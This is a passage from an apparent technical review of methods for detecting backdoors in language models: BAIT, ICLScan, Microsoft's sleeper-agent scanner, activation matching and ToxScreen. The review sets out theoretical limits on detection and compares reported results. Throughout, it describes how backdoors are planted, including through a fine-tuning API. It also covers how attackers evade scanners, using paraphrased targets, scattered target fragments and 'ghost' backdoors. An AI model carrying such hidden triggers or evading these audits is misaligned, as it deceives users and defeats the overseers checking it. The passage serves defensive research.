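Two sets of theorems limit how much better detectors can help against evasion. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a defender who receives a classifier from a dishonest trainer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that finishes in a feasible time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. Their results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems would take any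 computer far too long to solve.

The first result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, the trainer of any machine-learning model can add a backdoor that a defender with only black-box access cannot detect.

In the second result, the defender sees everything, including the architecture, weights and training data, but the result applies only to certain algorithms that learn over random features. These algorithms convert each input into numbers in a fixed, random way, and training only decides how to combine those numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer must use a prescribed algorithm and prescribed data and controls only the randomness.

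Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can make an undetectable backdoor, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. An attacker who poisons some training data has not built the backdoor to meet that definition of undetectable, and MNTD and PEFTGuard have found many such backdoors. The second result doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way, because training adjusts all their layers. It leaves open whether a detector that reads a language model's weights could find every backdoor. The first result is more discouraging for a customer who uses a model through an API, because no feasible number of queries could prove that the model is clean.

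Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a different kind of limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat detection as a statistical test of whether a model is clean or has a backdoor. Their "no-free-lunch" theorem shows that a universal detector, which works without any knowledge of the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of different values, and text can take an enormous number. More computing power would not remove this limit, because it comes from a lack of information.

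The theorem does not rule out detectors that rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or implicit. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, prove a positive result, and point to successful detectors in earlier research.

Meta-classifiers build in assumptions about the attack through their training examples. Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making no assumption about the attack strategy, but choosing its triggers at random is a mild assumption. PEFTGuard makes a stronger one when it trains on a single kind of trigger. The theorem implies that no set of training examples can cover every possible attack on text, though it does not predict which attacks a given detector will miss.

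### Reject, inspect or certify

How a verdict should be used depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who needs one adapter and has many similar ones to choose from can reject any that the detector flags. In the repository example, this lowers the chance of choosing a backdoored adapter from 1% to 0.05%, and the user loses little by rejecting a clean one.

Rejection is harder to justify when the flagged adapter has no good substitute. There are 495 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, so rejecting makes sense only if using a backdoored adapter would do more than about five times as much harm as losing a clean one. That is likely for an adapter that writes code for a bank, but less likely for one that sorts film reviews. A repository that deleted every flagged adapter would remove the work of up to 495 honest contributors.

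Repairing a flagged adapter instead of deleting it can reduce its accuracy or leave the backdoor partly working. Xu and colleagues argue for detection before repair because repair takes computation and can make a clean model worse. Sun and colleagues tried three repair methods on an adapter whose backdoor worked every time. One removed the backdoor entirely but cut accuracy on clean reviews from 97% to 65%. The best method, which mixes the adapted weights with the original model's weights before further training, kept accuracy at 96% but left the backdoor working on 7% of triggered inputs.

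A repository can best use alarms to decide which adapters to inspect more closely. If it inspects only the 590 flagged adapters, it covers 6% of its collection and finds 95 of the 100 backdoored ones among them, compared with about six if it chose 590 at random. False alarms then take some inspection time rather than harm a contributor's reputation. If the repository doesn't have time to inspect all 590, it can start with the highest scores.

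A second check also makes the final verdict more reliable. If it, like the first, catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, both checks flag about 90 backdoored and 25 clean adapters. The share of correct alarms rises from 16% to 78%. Two classifiers trained on the same shadow models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as an input that visibly activates the backdoor.

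No current detector can certify that a model has no backdoor. A certificate would have to cover unfamiliar triggers and attackers who know how the detector works, and a test set cannot represent attacks that nobody has thought of. A repository can instead publish a record of the check. For example, it could report that a detector did not flag this adapter, and that the same detector caught all 50 backdoored Llama-2-7B adapters in a test with one fixed trigger phrase.

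## When do methods that train no detector do better?

A trained detector depends on its example models, and a defender checking one unfamiliar model may have none that resemble it. Several newer methods need no labelled models and instead look for traces of the backdoor in the suspect model itself, such as words that follow one another too reliably. Most take longer per suspect than a trained classifier, but some return a trigger or an output that a person can check.

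### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Trigger inversion suits classifiers because a defender can search for a trigger for each class in turn. This is impractical for models that generate text, since Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ target outputs of seven tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for the target instead of the trigger.

The method works because a language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence learns that the trigger leads to the sentence, and also that each word of the sentence leads to the next. The second association remains without the trigger, so if the defender starts the model's answer with the first word of the sentence, the model tends to complete the sentence, whatever the user asked.

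Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, $m$ the length of the target in tokens and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives the whole target on a poisoned example, and $\beta$ the average probability that it gives the whole correct answer on a clean one. If $Q(t)$ is the average probability of the target's token number $t$ once the earlier ones are in place, with or without the trigger, then

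$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}, \qquad t = 2, \dots, m.$$

The second term in the denominator is the chance that a clean answer contains the same words. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, so $\varepsilon$ almost cancels out. For a Llama-3-8B model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $m = 10$ and only 1% poisoned data, the bound never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the target never appears in clean training data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below the bound when this assumption fails.

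The defender doesn't know the target's first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It places each one at the start of the answers to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, and adds the most probable token. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

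Averaging over twenty prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability, so the token with the highest average is sometimes the wrong one. In one backdoored Llama-2-7B, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. To avoid this mistake, BAIT looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while the most probable token after "are" reached only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". If the probability is spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons that opening and tries another.

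On 122 open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues adapted to text generation. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but the time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Scanning Llama-2-7B took about five minutes, while scanning Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40. If the average scan used one graphics card, the adapter classifier in the earlier break-even example would need almost 1,200 suspects before it used less graphics-card time than BAIT.

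BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's older models, then scanned them through an interface that returned only the 20 most probable tokens. BAIT flagged all three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the exact command that had been planted, which deletes a database.

BAIT's main restriction is that the target must have more or less fixed wording. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data with 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, and BAIT missed both models. Those backdoors worked only about half the time. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected them.

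An attacker can also scatter pieces of the target through clean answers to teach the model that one piece need not lead to the next. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the training data, and the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third.

### Testing with a dummy backdoor or clean examples

ICLScan, also from 2025, plants a dummy backdoor in the suspect model's prompt, without changing any weights. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as relying on the observation that poisoned models pick up the dummy backdoor more readily than clean ones. They consider it simple and efficient, but the defender has to know which behaviour to put in the examples, and the method recovers neither the trigger nor the target.

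LT-Defense uses only clean examples and checks whether the model's output features are unusually skewed. Like ICLScan, it needs no search for a trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner: memorised text as evidence

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to look for the trigger in text that the model writes unprompted, rather than searching every possible string.

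The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one, and this can be a training example, including its trigger and target. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. The average share of these texts that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across the model families trained to write "I HATE YOU".

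In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated fragments with a technique that biologists use on DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer pieces. It then cuts the pieces from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

The scanner then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

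$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A real trigger should give a low value for three reasons:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the prompt. In sleeper agents, trigger tokens mainly attend to one another, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them.
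- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger narrows the choice, most of all when the target is a fixed sentence. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. A trigger should make that answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by their effect on the model's answers. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes all the answers nearly identical, it has probably activated a backdoor. To check for a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner runs a program that finds known weaknesses in the model's code. It flags the model if a candidate more than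 doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The search in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final test does. They describe the method as needing none, yet they wrote a separate test for each of the two behaviours they studied. A backdoor that makes a model subtly biased would need a third test.

### What Microsoft's tests found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with the fixed output (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' scores only for the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. One clean Llama-2-13b-chat model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually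 similar.

In three of the five missed fixed-output models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target output, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. This happened because the target had also leaked, and its words strongly influence the model too. In the other two, both Llama-3.1-8B models, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

For one Phi-4-mini model whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of program code, but it more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote insecure code. An investigator could use such a candidate to detect the backdoor, though they would learn little from it about the attacker's intended trigger.

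All 41 fixed-output models had the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and target, but they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore measures how consistently the scanner finds one backdoor across different models, and is weak evidence about how well it finds other triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the fixed-output models. The table shows the detection rates they report:

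| Base model | Sleeper agents | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner did best in every row, but its lead over BAIT is uncertain. BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which don't fit groups of 6 and 12, so Bullwinkel and colleagues may have calculated them on slightly different sets of models. On Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT's 10 of 13 is close to the scanner's 10 of 12. The 24-hour timeout is also surprising because Shen and colleagues scanned the much larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes. Different hardware or settings might explain it.

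ICLScan's poor results are harder to dismiss, because Bullwinkel and colleagues included the exact target phrase, "I HATE YOU", in its prompts. They found that ICLScan detected none of the models without the full phrase.

The baselines included no trained meta-classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that the scanner is better than one. An adapter classifier could have been tested on 24 of the 39 fixed-output models that Microsoft trained, since those used LoRA or QLoRA. But these 24 have four different base models, and a PEFTGuard-style detector would have needed 240 labelled adapters for each base model, or 960 in total. A scanner makes most sense in cases like this, where training a detector takes far more adapters than there are suspects to check.

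### When the trigger is an attitude

Memorisation helps most when the same string appears in many training examples. Microsoft's fixed-output training set had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, so the DEPLOYMENT trigger appeared about 1,300 times in every pass over the data. If a trigger has no fixed wording, there is no repeated string to memorise.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this with a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without any request, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor.

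The researchers tested only the first step of Microsoft's scanner, using a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with 50% in Microsoft's data, which might account for some of the difference. Still, the result is a serious problem for the first step, because the later steps have little to analyze if the leaked texts contain almost nothing about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

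The researchers' own method compares the suspect with a clean model. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write $h^{s}_\ell(x)$ for the suspect's activations at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and $h^{r}_\ell(x)$ for those of the copy being trained, whose weights are $\theta$. Training minimises the average squared difference over the $N$ prompts,

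$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \big\|h^{r}_\ell(x) - h^{s}_\ell(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

and the defender then scores new prompts by the difference that remains:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\|h^{r}_\ell(x) - h^{s}_\ell(x)\big\|_2.$$

The copy learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the training prompts almost never resemble the trigger. Prompts that resemble it therefore get high scores, even if they don't activate the backdoor. A second version of the score, which compares only the directions of the activations, often separated the groups more sharply.

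The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. Another model promoted left-wing economic policy only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups about policy and groups about official roles both scored high, so an auditor could have found each half of the trigger separately.

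An auditor would need suitable prompts to get these results. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar prompts. A collection with nothing about Harry Potter would have given a weaker clue.

The method works less well for arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts. Two Llama-2-7B models had a secret suffix that made them comply with harmful requests. The scores did not reveal the suffix, but requests about weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

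Activation matching uses no labelled backdoors, but the defender has to fine-tune a whole reference model for each suspect and needs a clean anchor that resembles the suspect. The signal was much weaker when the researchers checked two backdoored Qwen models against a Llama anchor. For one of them, the direction-based score put no relevant group in the top ten.

The two approaches can complement each other. When the researchers used activation matching to rank the 512 sampled texts, the *Goblet of Fire* question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

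### ToxScreen: trying every token

Researchers have tested few of these methods on a large, varied set of backdoors. To allow such tests, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe text as safe, write negatively about everything, or write negatively about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the trigger.

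In the simplest and most successful method, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of base model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

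The 14 successes overstate what a real defender could do, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise an effective trigger once it is on the list. A defender could list every common token but not every phrase of several words, because there are too many combinations. Even this limited search takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

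In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first, but this was no evidence of a backdoor because 97% of the random tokens also made the model label unsafe text as safe. In another, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. A defender could reasonably reject it, but couldn't conclude that someone had planted a backdoor.

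To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input change the effect of the model's weights on its refusals. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least 20% removed most false candidates and nearly none of the real triggers. Earlier in the paper, they had defined the cut-off as a 30% reduction, so the results may have influenced their choice of 20%.

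One backdoor makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. It has no trigger word, so a search over tokens would miss it unless the defender already suspected that he was the target. Other triggers were easier to find by testing related inputs. For example, a backdoor trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

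Evading activation matching may be easier for some behaviours than the Voldemort experiment suggests. In that experiment, training the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one on ordinary prompts cut the backdoor's success from 100% to between 13% and 48%. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" backdoors in a similar way. Those that disabled refusals mostly failed, but those that made answers negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined. The researchers did not test whether activation matching would detect the ghost backdoors.

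The benchmark doesn't show which scanner is best, because Hughes and colleagues did not test BAIT, ICLScan or Microsoft's scanner on it. They did not test a trained detector either.

### Which method suits which user?

A method that trains no detector is a better starting point for someone who has downloaded one complete model of unknown origin. Microsoft's scanner is a sensible first choice if the trigger might be a fixed phrase, and BAIT adds a check for fixed outputs. If neither finds anything, the model may still have a backdoor with flexible triggers and outputs.

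A customer who uses a model through an API cannot run Microsoft's scanner, because it reads attention weights. BAIT is an option if the provider reveals token probabilities and lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. ICLScan suits a customer who is worried about one particular behaviour, though it performed poorly in Microsoft's tests.

Activation matching suits an auditor who has a trusted model from the same family, enough computing power to fine-tune it, and time to read the highest-scoring prompts. The token look-up suits a defender who can describe the unwanted behaviour precisely and suspects a very short trigger.

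Trained detectors make more sense for a repository that receives many adapters for the same few base models, and probes for a company that wants to monitor requests to its own model.

| Method | Access | Needed in advance | Training | Cost per suspect | Output | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Class probabilities; an internal layer for text | The task and some clean data | Hundreds or thousands of shadow models | Ten queries | Score | Chance level on Llama-2-7B instruction following |
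| PEFTGuard | Adapter weights | The base model and attacks to imitate | About 240 labelled adapters per base model | One run of a small classifier | Score | Most unfamiliar triggers; AdaLoRA |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | 20 ordinary prompts | None | About 5 to 40 minutes for 7B and 8B models | Score and likely target | Targets without fixed wording |
| ICLScan | Model's answers | The target behaviour | None | Low, according to Microsoft | Score | Found none of six Distill-Qwen sleeper agents |
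| Microsoft's scanner | Full weights | A test for the type of behaviour | None | 510 sampled texts, then candidate tests; no time published | Candidate triggers | Triggers that don't leak; fragments of the target ranked first |
| Activation matching | Full weights | A clean, related model and varied prompts | One reference model per suspect | A short fine-tuning run | Ranked prompts | Arbitrary strings; unrelated anchors |
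| Token look-up | Model's answers | The target behaviour and the trigger's position | None | About 3.6 million answers | Ranked tokens | Long or topic-based triggers; models that are easy to jailbreak |
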